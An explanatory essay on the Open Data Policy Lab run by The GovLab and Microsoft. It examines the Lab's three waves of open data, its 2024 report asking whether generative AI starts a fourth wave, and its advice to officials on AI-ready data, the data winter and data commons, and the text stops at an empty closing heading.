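# The Open Data Policy Lab and the fourth wave of open data

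## What is the Open Data Policy Lab, and what were the first three waves of open data?

The Open Data Policy Lab is a research and advisory programme that The GovLab, a research centre at New York University, runs in partnership with Microsoft. It began in April 2020 and advises public officials on opening their organisations' data and putting it to new uses. The Lab describes the history of open data as a series of "waves", each with its own aim and method. It set out three waves in 2020, and in 2023 it began to ask whether generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, was starting a fourth.

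Open data is data that anyone may access, use and redistribute free of charge, in a form that computers can process. *A Fourth Wave of Open Data?* (Chafetz, Saxena and Verhulst, 2024), the Lab's main report on AI, defines it in much the same way. Suppose a city posts a file of its parking tickets, with one row for each ticket giving the date, street, offence and fine. The file is open data if anyone can download it as a spreadsheet and republish it without paying. A scan of a printout would not qualify, because a computer cannot easily sort or add up a picture of a table.

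The file also needs metadata, which is information about a dataset, such as its units, dates, source and method of collection. Here it would show whether the "fine" column holds the amount charged or the amount paid, and whether the count includes cancelled tickets. Provenance is the record of where data came from and what changes people have made to it. It might show that officers typed the tickets into handheld devices and a clerk later deleted the number plates. A data steward is a person or team responsible for getting an organisation's data reused responsibly. *The Third Wave of Open Data Toolkit* (Young, Zahuranec and colleagues, 2021) gives stewards the job of finding outside partners, managing the data carefully and making sure that someone acts on the results. In this example, the steward would be whoever decides to remove the number plates, answers the researchers' emails and follows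 up with the transport department about their findings.

### Who runs the Lab, and why it began

The GovLab, short for the Governance Laboratory, studies how advances in science and technology can change the way institutions make decisions. Its *Team* page lists Stefaan Verhulst and Beth Simone Noveck first. Verhulst is a co-founder and a research professor at New York University's engineering school. Noveck founded the White House Open Government Initiative and directs The GovLab from Northeastern University, so the organisation has ties to both universities. Verhulst has been involved throughout the Lab's work on the waves. He wrote its founding statement and co-wrote both the 2020 paper and the 2024 report.

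That founding statement mostly lists disappointments. In *From Idea to Reality*, Verhulst granted that governments now published large datasets and that some companies had begun to share theirs. But he wrote that projects had trouble growing past their first pilots, state and local efforts were especially weak, and many data owners still doubted that opening their data was worth the effort. The Lab was meant to be a resource for officials who wanted to release data without undermining privacy. It opened when much of the world was entering lockdown. The GovLab's *A Selection of Activities, Achievements, and Future Priorities on the First Anniversary* (2021) describes strong demand for COVID-19 data and a shortage of the laws, systems and people needed to use it.

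The Lab sorts its work into analysis, guidance, community and action, which includes papers, toolkits, collections of case studies, training and events. In its first year it published a report with the OECD on open data in the early pandemic and ran a four-month course for 20 senior decision-makers, who each left with a data reuse strategy for their organisation. It added a policy summit in May 2022. The Open Data Policy Lab's *Announcing New Global, Nonpartisan Summit on State of Open Data Policy* (2022) described the Lab as a collaboration between The GovLab and Microsoft. The fourth summit took place in September 2025.

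### Microsoft's part

Microsoft announced the Lab on 21 April 2020 as part of a larger Open Data Campaign. Microsoft's *Closing the data divide* (2020) explains the company's reasoning. Fewer than 100 companies collected more than half of the data from online interactions, though this figure is a proxy based on services that track web traffic and app use, not a count of the data. About half of all people with technical AI skills worked in the technology sector, and the consultancy PwC expected around 70% of AI's economic value to go to the United States and China. Microsoft called the gap a "data divide" and promised 20 data-sharing collaborations by 2022.

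It also adopted five principles for its own sharing: open, usable, empowering, secure and private. It said usability was the hardest of these and the key to the rest, because organisations cannot pool records kept in a mix of Word files, PDFs and paper. The Lab was the part of the campaign meant to help governments.

Microsoft's launch statement, the Lab's anniversary review and The GovLab's *Open Data Policy Lab* project page do not give the amount or terms of Microsoft's funding for the Lab. The project page lists Microsoft as the only partner. The GovLab has had other backers for its wider work. *Sharing the open data retrospective*, from the philanthropic funder Luminate, counts The GovLab among a group of open data organisations that together received more than $50 million.

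AI developers have an obvious commercial interest in open data. Generative AI models learn from very large collections of text, images and sound, and governments hold a lot of all three. Microsoft's *Government Data Commons*, a technical guide for officials, states that developing such models depends heavily on access to data at scale. It advises governments to put public records online by default, leave web crawlers unblocked, and not hold data back while they improve its metadata. It also recommends Microsoft's own Azure products for the work. Microsoft therefore stands to gain both by training models on the data and by selling the tools that prepare it.

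This doesn't make the advice wrong. Start-ups and rivals can also use any open dataset that Microsoft can use, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, presented the campaign in those terms. He warned in Axios' *Microsoft announces big open data push* (2020) that the companies collecting most of the data would, if left unchecked, also collect the benefits of AI. GeekWire pointed out the same day that Microsoft was among the companies benefiting from the divide it wanted to close. Open data is also most valuable to those with the computing power to exploit it, so equal access may not bring equal benefit. Microsoft's promise to make its own work "open by default" covered its social impact initiatives, starting with a broadband dataset that the company called small.

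The Lab is open about Microsoft's help. Young and colleagues thank the company for supporting both the Lab and its inquiry into the third wave. In the 2024 report, Chafetz and colleagues thank Gretchen Deo and Sonia Cooper of Microsoft for helping them arrive at their topic and for being "instrumental in securing the resources". A footnote credits Deo with an example about adapting a language model to answer questions on crop disease in California. Deo, Cooper and a third Microsoft employee, Michael Tjalve, were among the fourteen peer reviewers, and Tjalve also took part in the workshops behind the report.

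The report's peer review consisted of comments on a first draft from named readers, some of them close to the subject. One reviewer, Amra Dorjbayar, runs Wobby, a company whose product is one of the report's case studies. A careful reader can piece together the sponsor's role from the acknowledgements and footnotes. The acknowledgements leave out what a company like Microsoft gains when governments make their data easier for AI to use, which is the omission most relevant to the report's advice.

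### The three waves

In the Lab's account, the first wave of open data began with freedom of information laws, which date from the middle of the twentieth century. Under these laws, which were meant to remove secrecy, a person asks for particular records and the government has to respond. A reporter who wanted to see parking tickets, for example, would write to the city and wait. GovLab researchers fault the first wave for its narrow audience. In The Conversation's *What the drive for open science data can learn from the evolving history of open government data*, they say it mainly served journalists, lawyers and activists, because few other people had the time, money and expertise to keep asking.

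The second wave came with the web of the 2000s and was inspired by open source software. Governments would publish their data by default, rather than on request, on portals such as the American data.gov. The 2025 slides *A Fourth Wave of Open Data?* (Verhulst, 2025) describe this as a change from "pull" to "push". The aim grew from holding government to account to improving how it works, and the users now included start-ups, larger companies, governments and civic technologists, who build software for public purposes. Activists in New York used open datasets to expose improper ticketing by the city's police. In Ghana, open data helped small farmers get better prices for their crops.

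The Lab criticises this second approach because agencies released whatever data they already had with little idea of who would use it, so many datasets covered subjects the public did not care about. The Lab also says the approach favoured large institutions, usually national governments, over local ones with fewer resources, and left out private companies' data.

In the third wave, people start with a purpose and look for data that would serve it, whether the data is held by a public body or a company. The intended users are community groups, charities, academics and small businesses. One of the Lab's examples is the NYC Recovery Data Partnership, which combined public and private data during the pandemic. In the parking ticket example, a city might work with a neighbourhood association and a delivery firm to find out why vans keep double-parking on one street. The Lab's later writing ties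 the fourth wave to the arrival of generative AI rather than to a failing of the third.

The third wave also stretches the meaning of "open". Much of the private data goes to selected partners through what the Lab calls data collaboratives, in which organisations from different sectors exchange data for a public benefit. For example, the location-data company Cuebiq gave researchers access to its records to study social distancing. This was useful, but the records were not open data by the Lab's own definition, because the public could not download or share them.

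### The Summer of Open Data and the 2020 paper

The Lab's account of the third wave grew out of a series of online conversations. From July to September 2020, it ran the Summer of Open Data with the Open Data Institute (ODI), the Open Data Charter, the Digital Trade & Data Governance Hub and BrightHive. Over ten panels, they heard from 29 data professionals, including Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, and Theo Blackwell, London's chief digital officer. Many panellists complained that unclear rules made organisations afraid to share data. Others hoped the public would gain the skills to take part in data projects instead of just consuming the results.

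The paper followed in October. Verhulst, Young and colleagues (2020), in *The Emergence of a Third Wave of Open Data*, combined what the panels had said with several years of The GovLab's own practical experience. They built the third wave on four pillars:

- Publishing with purpose, which means matching the supply of data to a demand for it.
- Partnerships and data collaboration, with community organisations, small businesses, local governments and others who know how to turn data into action.
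- Open data at the subnational level, with resources for the cities, states and provinces that earlier efforts had neglected.
- Data responsibility and data rights, which includes weighing the risks of using data against the risks of leaving it unused.

Eight recommended actions follow from the pillars, and the 2021 toolkit turns them into guidance for organisations.

### Are the waves history or argument?

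The Lab sometimes describes the third wave as something already happening and sometimes as something it proposes. The paper's abstract refers to attributes that "appear emergent", while Verhulst, Young and colleagues say in their summary that the paper "sets out an agenda". A few months later The GovLab combined the two, calling the third wave "a finding that we need a new approach". Ten panels can show what frustrates practitioners and what they would like instead, but they can't do much to establish that a new period has begun. Better evidence would be some measure of change, such as the share of data releases that began with a user's request.

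The waves also overlapped in time. Verhulst's founding statement cites Valassis, a direct-mail company that shared its address database with community groups in New Orleans so that they could track, block by block, who had returned after Hurricane Katrina. This is third-wave practice, but the hurricane struck in 2005, four years before data.gov opened. The first wave was also far from finished when the second was well under way. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) reported from the 2013 Open Data Barometer, an international survey, that only about half of the countries studied had reasonably strong laws on access to information. *Towards Open Data Across the Pond*, a chapter in a law series, describes open data and freedom of information laws as influencing each other, which fits this evidence better than the idea that one replaced the other.

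Not everyone divides open data into the same waves. *Third wave of open data* (Boone, van Loenen and Musa, 2021) uses the phrase for the data of public undertakings, which are state-controlled companies such as utilities and transport operators.

The people who named the third wave were also already working to bring it about. One of the paper's eight actions is to create new data intermediaries, firms that match holders of data with users, and the GovLab researchers writing in The Conversation name BrightHive, a co-organiser of the panels, as a model. Another is to appoint data stewards, whom the Lab trains. Microsoft was closer to the discussions than the list of organisers suggests, because the ODI had taken it on as a commercial partner that April and one panellist worked for LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. None of this is improper, and people who do the work are often the first to notice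 a change in it. But it makes the third wave a proposal with some good examples behind it, while the first two waves are a fair, if simplified, account of how the movement's emphasis shifted.

The proposal has a weakness, which the Lab's own best example shows. The New York activists caught the police writing improper tickets because the data was already public and nobody had to approve their purpose first. A police department that published data only to meet an agreed demand would have had a strong reason to refuse the activists' request.

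## What did the Lab mean by a fourth wave, and what data does generative AI need?

The Lab first raised the idea of a fourth wave as a question for a panel on 17 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It invited four guests to discuss how generative AI might change the way people use open data, how to use the two responsibly, and whether AI would "enable a Fourth Wave of Open Data".

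According to The GovLab's summary, the guests were hopeful but had conditions. Oliver Wise, then chief data officer at the US Department of Commerce, liked the idea of a simple interface to public data but warned that an AI tool working from incomplete or poor data could produce misinformation and damage trust in public institutions. Holly Krambeck of the World Bank expected AI to help people who can't write code work with those who can. Hubert Beroche, founder of Urban AI, thought the largest cities might build their own systems while smaller ones shared or imported them. Sonia Cooper of Microsoft described AI as a "co-pilot" that leaves people in control. The panel's list of next steps included making government data easier for web crawlers to read.

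The Lab published a report on the question in May 2024. Chafetz and colleagues reviewed the literature, held two 90-minute sessions with experts and then interviewed specialists for 30 minutes each. They list 27 participants in the sessions, from governments, charities, companies and AI research. Participants in the first session concluded that open data was not ready for generative AI, and that nobody could make it ready without first specifying what it would be used for. This changed the project, and the team then drafted five scenarios, or ways of combining open data and AI, and took them to the second session. This is a sensible way to collect practitioners' views and examples, but it did not include testing an AI system on official data.

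### An argument in two directions

The report's central claim is that AI makes open data easier to use and open data makes AI's answers better.

Chafetz and colleagues observe that much open data comes in formats that only people with technical skills can use. A conversational interface lets people question a dataset in ordinary language, so a shopkeeper could ask about local unemployment without opening a spreadsheet. AI can also turn tables into plain text or audio and draft codebooks, which explain what each column of a dataset means.

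On the second point, they argue that AI models often get facts wrong, and that data from governments and researchers would give the models more reliable material. This data could also widen the range of subjects, languages and points of view the models cover.

Either half could be true without the other. A good interface would help the shopkeeper even if no AI company trained a model on the data behind it, and a company could train on every public dataset without making the government's website any easier to use. The paper also cautions that people who receive a link to an official source may not check it, and that data literacy will not improve by itself.

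### Four questions and a changing answer

Chafetz and colleagues proposed four questions for deciding whether a fourth wave had begun:

- Is open data becoming AI-ready, so that its format, quality, metadata and terms of use suit a stated use by an AI system?
- Is it moving towards data commons, which are pools of data that suppliers and users govern jointly under agreed rules of access?
- Are AI tools giving people a conversational way into open data?
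- Will AI raise the quality of the data and make its provenance clearer?

These questions are useful, but without thresholds it is unclear how many datasets would have to be AI-ready, or how many people would have to use a conversational interface, for the answer to be yes. The last question is also partly circular. In it, good quality and clear provenance are benefits that AI might bring, but elsewhere in the report officials must supply them before AI can make proper use of their data.

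*A Fourth Wave of Open Data?* (May 2024) says that the existence of a fourth wave "has yet to be determined", and a footnote adds that the paper is "not meant to be a position paper". Ten months later, The GovLab's post *Fourth Wave of Open Data Seminar* (2025) described the same work as "a report arguing in favor of there being a 'fourth wave of open data'". The post also restated most of the four questions as features of the new era, in which open data would be conversational, AI-ready and a foundation for data commons. It offered no new measurements to explain the change.

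Verhulst was less consistent. He kept the question mark in the title of his slides for a European Union conference ten days after the post, but by September he had dropped the caution. The GovLab's *Reimagining Data Access, Readiness, and Governance in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that he told the Lab's annual summit that mass adoption of generative AI "signals entrance into the Fourth Wave". Mass adoption is not one of the four tests, and millions of people can use chatbots that never consult official data.

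The March 2025 post introduced a seminar called "Why the Fourth Wave Matters", and two of its three guests gave reasons for doubt. Renata Ávila of Open Knowledge, a long-standing open data organisation, thought generative AI would let people do much more with data, but said the movement of 2010 had faded along with its funding. She wanted the skills and tools applied to urgent problems such as climate change, not to a standalone movement. Anastasija Nikiforova of the University of Tartu said that access to AI was spreading while access to data had stagnated. She feared "data hoarding" by governments and AI companies that see their data as a competitive advantage. The GovLab connected this to a "data winter", a period in which access to data for public purposes shrinks. The third guest, Gretchen Deo of Microsoft, was more optimistic.

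Counting four waves is also a choice. *From the evolution of public data ecosystems to the evolving horizons* (2024), published the same month as the Lab's report, places generative AI in a "sixth generation" of public data systems.

### Five scenarios

Interest in the five scenarios has lasted longer than interest in the question of a fourth wave. Data Stewards (2026), a network for people The GovLab has trained, was still discussing the report in March 2026. The scenarios are based on the idea that a dataset can be good enough for one use and useless for another, so an official should choose the use first.

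Suppose a state labour office publishes a table of monthly unemployment by county. One row gives Alder County, March, a labour force of 50,000, 2,050 people unemployed and a rate of 4.1%. The table is structured data because every row has the same columns. The office's written commentary on the figures is unstructured. Chafetz and colleagues set the following requirements for each scenario.

| Scenario | Data it needs | Metadata it needs |
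| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Large, diverse, representative and unstructured | Clear sourcing |
| Adaptation | Accurate, relevant to the task and balanced across categories | Labels, how people collected and annotated the data, standard column layouts, maps of how things relate |
| Inference and insight generation | High-quality, complete and consistent tables | Collection methods, source, version |
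| Data augmentation | Faithful to real data and ethically produced | How the data was generated, privacy checks, possible biases |
| Open-ended exploration | Diverse and comprehensive | Source and copyright, biases and limits, which records refer to the same thing |

### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a model, and it uses a vast and varied body of data. A language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The unemployment table would be a tiny part of that data. The model might learn that counties have unemployment rates and that most are below 10%, but nobody could rely on it to reproduce Alder County's 4.1%. The office's commentary would probably be more useful, since the Lab asks for as much human-made text and imagery as possible.

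Their main example is Prithvi, a model that NASA and IBM trained on NASA's Harmonized Landsat and Sentinel-2 archive, which combines images from American and European satellites. *Geospatial foundation models for image analysis* (2024) describes how Prithvi learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images. Developers can then adapt the model to jobs such as mapping crops.

The case supports the advice about diversity. The first Prithvi was trained only on 2017 images of the contiguous United States, according to *AlphaEarth Foundations* (2025). Its successor was trained on 4.2 million samples from around the world and did 8% better across a range of tasks, according to *Prithvi-EO-2.0* (2024). The developers also gave the new model information about time and location, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the wider data.

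Prithvi gives less support to the idea that pretraining can rely on rough data. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025), which concerns compact versions of Prithvi for use on spacecraft, reports that NASA prepares the archive by correcting for the atmosphere, aligning the images, adjusting for the viewing angle and masking clouds. Prithvi benefited from years of careful preparation by a public agency, which few county labour offices could match.

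### Adaptation

Adaptation takes a model that has already been through pretraining and suits it to a particular task. There are two main methods.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data. The labour office could write several thousand questions about its table, with correct answers, and train a model on them. The model would learn how statisticians describe changes in figures, for example that a rise from 4% to 5% is one percentage point, not 1%. It would not learn next month's figures unless someone trained it again.

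In retrieval-augmented generation, the system fetches relevant data, and the model then answers from it. If someone asks about Alder County in March, the system finds that row and passes it to the model with the question. When the April figures arrive, the office only has to add them to the store. Accuracy matters much more here than in pretraining, because one wrong row can lead directly to a wrong answer.

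Chafetz and colleagues write that retrieval needs more data and computing power than fine-tuning. This is doubtful as a general rule. A retrieval system can work with a single table and without further training of the model, though it uses extra computing power each time someone asks a question.

Their main example of fine-tuning is LLaMandement, which the French government built to summarise amendments to bills. A single bill can attract thousands of amendments, averaging about two pages each, and civil servants have to summarise them for ministers. In *LLaMandement*, Gesnouin, Tannier and colleagues (2024) describe collecting 15,397 pairs of amendments and summaries from SIGNALE, the government's platform for handling amendments, and using them to fine-tune versions of Llama, Meta's language model.

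Ten experienced drafters of tax law then scored summaries of 30 amendments without knowing who or what had written them. Summaries by the best fine-tuned model averaged 15.1 out of 20, and those written by humans averaged 16.5. The model's scores also varied more, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points against 5.2, which suggests that it was less consistent.

The Lab's report gets an important detail wrong. It says the French team fine-tuned the version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, but the team fine-tuned the 7-billion and 13-billion versions. They tried the 70-billion version without fine-tuning, and it scored 15.5 when its instructions included a few examples of good summaries. The government's data therefore brought a model less than a fifth of the size, and so cheaper to run, almost level with the large one. But the large model still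 did marginally better with those few examples than the small one did after fine-tuning on 15,397.

It is also a slightly odd case of open data improving AI, because the data became open as a result of the AI project. The summaries came from briefing files that civil servants had written for ministers, and Gesnouin and colleagues published the training pairs along with the models.

### Inference and insight generation

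In this scenario, a model answers questions that require combining several rows of a dataset. A user might ask which counties have had rising unemployment for three consecutive months. The system turns the question into a calculation, runs it on the table and describes the result. The report lists StatGPT, Wobby and Census GPT under this scenario. All three let users ask questions about official statistics.

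The table has to be complete because a missing month would break the calculation, perhaps without the user noticing. It has to be consistent because a county that changed its boundaries in February might seem to have gained 500 unemployed people. Version control matters because statistical offices revise their figures. If the office later changed Alder County's March rate to 4.4%, two users could get different answers and have no way to tell why.

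Chafetz and colleagues write that tools limited to particular datasets are usually more accurate and less prone to invented answers than general ones. This is plausible, but their source is an interview with Wobby's chief executive.

Reasoning about a table overlaps with retrieval, since a system usually has to fetch the table first. The overlap has grown since 2024. The March 2026 discussion at Data Stewards covered the report alongside the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI systems to connect to outside data and tools. An assistant connected this way can find the unemployment table and do the calculation in one go.

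### Data augmentation

Augmentation means expanding or enriching the data used for training. One way is to make synthetic data, which resembles real data without copying actual records. The office could use the unemployment table to generate records for 50,000 imaginary workers in Alder County, 2,050 of them unemployed. Researchers could practise on these records without seeing anyone's personal details. The office could also publish an ontology, a formal description of a subject's categories and how they relate. In it, the labour force would include unemployed people but not retired ones.

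The main example comes from Australia, where privacy rules and cost make health records hard to obtain. Diouf, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) released records of 117,258 synthetic Queensland patients in *Australian synthetic healthcare data with Synthea*. They adapted Synthea, a tool that combines public statistics on population and disease with models of how illnesses progress, and used no real patient data. The models simulate each patient's life from birth, with set probabilities of falling ill and receiving treatment.

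That protects privacy, but the records are only as realistic as the rules behind them. Diouf, Grimes and colleagues (2023), in *An approach for generating realistic Australian synthetic healthcare data*, warned that the models might differ from Australian practice and that Synthea misses links between diseases that are modelled separately. In their sample, every patient with Alzheimer's disease had a dementia management plan, whereas real health records would probably be less uniform.

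Synthea is a simulation that experts build by hand, not generative AI. The Queensland project therefore shows that open statistics can produce useful synthetic records, but not that generative AI can produce such records or that a generative model improves after training on them. The Australian team was still working on machine learning methods when it presented the results.

### Open-ended exploration

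The last scenario starts without a fixed question. The labour office might let a system look for patterns across its own table, bus timetables, school results and business closures. The system might find that unemployment tends to rise after a county loses a bus route. This would be a hypothesis for someone to check, since a failing local economy could cause both. The system would also need to know that "St Clair" in one file and "Saint Clair County" in another are the same place. Matching records in this way is called entity reconciliation.

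This is the vaguest of the five, and its two examples don't fit it well because they are closer to retrieval than to discovery. NEPAccess, a University of Arizona project, helps people find American environmental reviews, but the paper acknowledges that it mostly retrieves documents and can't yet analyse them. Parla, a Berlin prototype, answers questions from more than 10,000 city documents.

### Problems with the framework

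The scenarios give officials a practical way to begin, but the report's claims about them conflict in places, most clearly on provenance. Chafetz and colleagues want new standards for recording where data came from, and they list clear sourcing among the needs of pretraining. Yet they also write that applying provenance standards to AI training "could limit development significantly" and would probably not be feasible. They may well be right about the difficulty, but a dataset is hardest to follow in pretraining, so the exception removes the standard where data holders would most want it.

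*Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (Zable and Verhulst, 2026) describes the same problem from the data holder's side. It draws on two forecasting sessions that The GovLab held with nineteen senior practitioners in 2025 and 2026, and concludes that once data enters a training process, its later use is difficult to trace, attribute, audit or contest.

The report has a similar difficulty with accuracy. It says that open data in pretraining can make models more accurate, then repeats an unsourced claim that the accuracy of the data is "less critical" at this stage. Both can be true, because a model may learn a lot from a large and varied collection despite individual errors. But that argument favours quantity, and gives an AI company little reason to prefer a labour office's checked figures to any other text of the same length, even though reliability was supposed to be the special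 contribution of official data.

Some of the cases also fall outside the report's subject, which is data from governments, statistical offices and researchers. ELMo, the report's second example of pretraining, is a language model trained on a public benchmark of nearly a billion words, and a later version added Wikipedia and news. ELMo is good evidence that freely available text helps models, but it provides no evidence that official statistics such as unemployment tables do.

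Several peer reviewers were worried about the ethics and privacy of combining open data with generative AI. A footnote mentions the concern and states that the paper "is not an ethical review of generative AI practices". Limiting a paper's scope is reasonable, but privacy is hard to separate from the question of whether data is ready. If a small county reports nine newly unemployed people in a month, an AI system could name most of them by combining the figure with news of a shop closing and an old staff page, even though each source might be harmless on its own. The report recommends ethics boards and technical protections, but its table of requirements includes nothing about privacy in the row for open-ended exploration, which an official would use to assess the unemployment data for that purpose.

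## What does the Lab advise public officials to do?

In 2021 the Lab mainly advised officials on how to organise an agency so that other people could reuse its data. In 2024 it turned to preparing data for AI systems, and since 2025 much of its work has been on data commons. The newer advice adds to the older advice without replacing it.

### Organising the work

The March 2021 toolkit has a short primer on each of the eight actions in the 2020 paper, starting with the data steward. Young and colleagues advise agencies to write the steward's role into their formal policies, because pilot projects often fail when leaders, priorities or funding change. They also want the steward to have real authority, because departments that run separate data projects can work against one another.

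Three more actions concern how the agency itself works. It should spread data skills beyond a specialist team to senior managers, who approve the spending. It should publish rules on when it shares data and under what licence. It should also keep a record of its decisions about data, showing who handles the data and who decides what it is for. In the parking ticket example, the record would show who chose to delete the number plates, and why. Young and colleagues point out that a decision tree or a simple log is enough.

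The other four actions aim to get the data used. Young and colleagues think advocates have relied too much on general arguments for transparency. They want officials to pick a specific problem, preferably phrased as a question, and find out which organisations would benefit from an answer. They favour letting many people use the data, partly because a project that serves only a handful of analysts is easy to end. Agencies without the lawyers or secure systems they need can turn to intermediaries. The public should get plain-language guides to the data and a say in its reuse. They also suggest trying newer technical methods such as differential privacy, which lets an agency release findings about a dataset without revealing the personal details in it.

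This advice is sensible but general, as Young and colleagues admit. They offer principles and leave the details of collecting and storing data to each organisation. The GovLab's *Announcing the Open Data Policy Lab's City Incubator* acknowledged that cities needed "more tailored guidance" and offered it to ten officials. *Global city data projects selected for inaugural NYU incubator* (Wray, 2021) reported that the free six-month scheme took people from six countries. Their projects included a map of road accidents in Mendoza, Argentina, and a diversity dashboard for Winnipeg, Canada.

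Five years later, the Lab's advice still centres on the steward. The reasons for having one have changed more than the job itself, and now include AI. *The Case for Strategic Data Stewardship* (2026) describes the skills the job needs and adds a planning tool, the Data Stewardship Canvas, for use in data commons and other sharing arrangements. According to The GovLab, 23 people worked through the whole canvas at a month-long course in Milan in spring 2026, from finding out who needs the data to measuring its impact.

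### Preparing data for AI

Chafetz and colleagues made five recommendations in the 2024 report, on documentation, quality, interoperability, accessibility and ethics. For the state labour office with its table of county unemployment, they could mean the following:

- Documentation: write down how the office defines "unemployed", and put the date of the latest revision in the file.
- Quality: check every month that the columns agree. In Alder County, 2,050 unemployed people out of 50,000 should give 4.1%.
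- Interoperability: use the same standard code for each county in every file, so that a computer can join the unemployment table to the bus timetables.
- Accessibility: offer the table as a simple spreadsheet file that anyone can download without filling in a form.
- Ethics: ask an ethics board to look at figures for very small groups before releasing them.

The Lab next extended the FAIR principles to AI. Under these principles, which date from 2016, data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. In *Moving Toward the FAIR-R Principles*, Verhulst, Zahuranec and Chafetz argue that FAIR does not in itself address the needs of AI, and they add an R for "Readiness for AI". They connect this readiness with better data labelling, provenance tracking and new technical standards.

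Whether data is "ready" depends on the use, a difficulty the 2024 report had already noted. Verhulst asks in *From FAIR to FAIR-R and FAIR²* what kind of AI the data should be ready for. At the Lab's seminar on AI-ready data in May 2025, Chris Shaffer of BrightQuery, a company that had evaluated US government data, said the term could refer to training a language model, running a chatbot, answering questions about tables or making predictions. The GovLab reports that his company looked for what these uses had in common and settled on accessibility and interoperability, both already part of FAIR. He had found that even data meant for the public was often hard to extract from agencies' websites.

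At the same seminar, Stefan Baack of the Mozilla Foundation described a workshop of 30 AI scholars and practitioners on building training data from openly licensed material. Such material was plentiful, but much of it had never been digitised or existed only as poor scans, and many web pages had terms of use that only a person could interpret. An agency can easily fix the last problem by choosing a standard licence and stating it in a form that software can read.

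*"AI-Ready Data" is the wrong framing* (2025) argues against treating AI-ready data as a separate category. On this view, a dataset must already meet all four FAIR principles to be useful for training AI, and publishers lack an "implementation profile", a document that spells out what the principles mean for one kind of data and one group of users. This is the better advice for working officials, because whoever prepares the file needs to know which format and labels to use, although a fifth principle may persuade a minister to pay for the work.

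The fifth principle has nevertheless spread. Spain's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2025), presented it in August 2025. A month later, the International Science Council's *Data and AI for Science* (2025) recommended FAIR-R to scientists and data stewards, alongside Croissant, a standard format for describing datasets to machine-learning software. Croissant provides the kind of specific instruction that FAIR-R lacks, as does some of the guidance in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Open Data* (2025).

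In July 2026 Verhulst, a co-founder of The GovLab, published *What Open Data Stewards Can Learn from Corporate Guidance on AI-Ready Data*, which draws practical lessons from McKinsey's *AI data readiness*, an article for chief data officers. He reasons that companies have had to make data work for AI at scale, under audit and with consequences for failure. He adds that companies mostly want reliable outputs and lower costs, while public bodies also owe people equity, openness and accountability, so some of the lessons will need adapting and others won't apply.

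McKinsey mainly argues that companies need to link their documents to their databases in a shared foundation that they can govern, trace and reuse across AI tools. They should define what is "good enough" for each use and don't have to perfect the data first, which is close to the thinking behind the Lab's five scenarios. The article also describes a fault that older quality checks miss. A document can be correct as a whole, but an AI system may retrieve an outdated or incomplete piece of it and give a wrong answer. If the labour office revises Alder County's March rate to 4.4% and leaves its old commentary online, a chatbot may keep quoting 4.1%.

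McKinsey recommends tracking which version of a document the system indexed, which passages it retrieved and how it combined them. A company can do this because it runs the AI tools itself. The labour office can number its revisions and mark old commentary as out of date, but it cannot inspect a chatbot belonging to someone who downloaded its table. Publishers of open data can therefore follow McKinsey's advice on versions but not most of its advice on monitoring.

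### The data winter

The Lab urges agencies to prepare their data for AI, but warns that AI also gives data holders a reason to restrict access to theirs. It argues that AI developers gather huge amounts of material from the web, and that the people who supplied it see little benefit, lose trust and restrict access. These restrictions affect researchers and charities as well as AI companies. The GovLab's *Why Responsible Data Access will determine the Future of AI* (2025) warns that AI without good data will be biased, of poor quality and of little use for society's needs.

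At the Lab's policy summit in September 2025, Verhulst said that the availability of open data was "rapidly declining". According to The GovLab, he cited countries that restrict access to national climate data and social media companies that tightly control data from their platforms. The climate restrictions are a loss of open data, but most social media platform data was never open.

Other evidence from the summit suggested the opposite. Johannes Jütting of PARIS21, which supports national statistical systems, spoke of a "summer" for official statistics, with more than 162 countries better able to produce and govern data. Verhulst himself mentioned new laws that widen access, such as the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act. Many countries may also have little open data to lose. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said that most of the world was still working on the first wave,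 which he described as producing and opening data at all.

The Lab also keeps a repository of data policies from around the world and added 11 developments to it in early 2026. A count of new policies doesn't show whether access is shrinking, because one ministry can pass an open data law while another takes down its files. The GovLab came close to acknowledging this gap in measurement in April 2026, when it published a post on the data winter whose title refers to what Stanford University's AI Index "doesn't yet measure". For now, the data winter is a plausible concern supported by some good examples.

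If the worry is right, uncontrolled collection is one reason data holders restrict access, which complicates the advice in Microsoft's guide to leave web crawlers unblocked. At the summit, Venkatesh Hariharan of the Open Invention Network described a project in which 45,000 volunteers collected samples of Telugu, an Indian language, and said that only open source projects should get a licence to use datasets like this. That would protect the volunteers, but the data would no longer be open in the Lab's sense.

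### Setting up a data commons

The Lab proposes responding to the data winter with data commons, in which suppliers and users agree on the rules. In March 2025 Chafetz, Zahuranec and Verhulst published *A Blueprint to Unlock New Data Commons for AI*. It has four modules, with worksheets, a list of useful data types and a list of possible uses. The GovLab's *Launch* (2025) names libraries, universities and research centres as the main audience and mentions governments as another example of a data holder.

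Suppose the labour office notices that its job centre advisers can't tell people which training courses lead to jobs nearby. The office has its unemployment table, local colleges have records of who finished which course, and a recruitment website has job adverts.

The first module matches the demand for data with the supply. The office would ask the advisers what they need to know, check what the colleges and the website could provide, and sketch a small prototype, perhaps an AI assistant that looks up current records for only Alder County.

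The second module is about governance. The office would bring in the colleges, the website's operator and some jobseekers to agree who may use the records and for what. They might give job centres and researchers access, bar anyone from training a commercial model on the course records, and hide any group of fewer than ten people. They would then put these rules in a formal agreement.

In the third module, the partners build the commons and make sure everyone has a reason to take part. Someone has to work out that "care assistant" in one file and "home health aide" in another are the same job. The website's operators might want figures on upcoming graduates in exchange for its adverts, and would probably leave after the pilot if they got nothing in return.

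The last module is evaluation. The advisers could check 100 of the assistant's answers. If 20 were wrong, and 15 of those relied on adverts for jobs already filled, the partners would know to update the adverts weekly instead of monthly.

The unemployment table doesn't need a commons, because it contains no personal records and anyone can already download it. The office should keep it open and apply the new rules only to the course records and adverts. Moving existing open data behind a membership agreement would add to the data winter.

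### Who runs data commons, and who pays?

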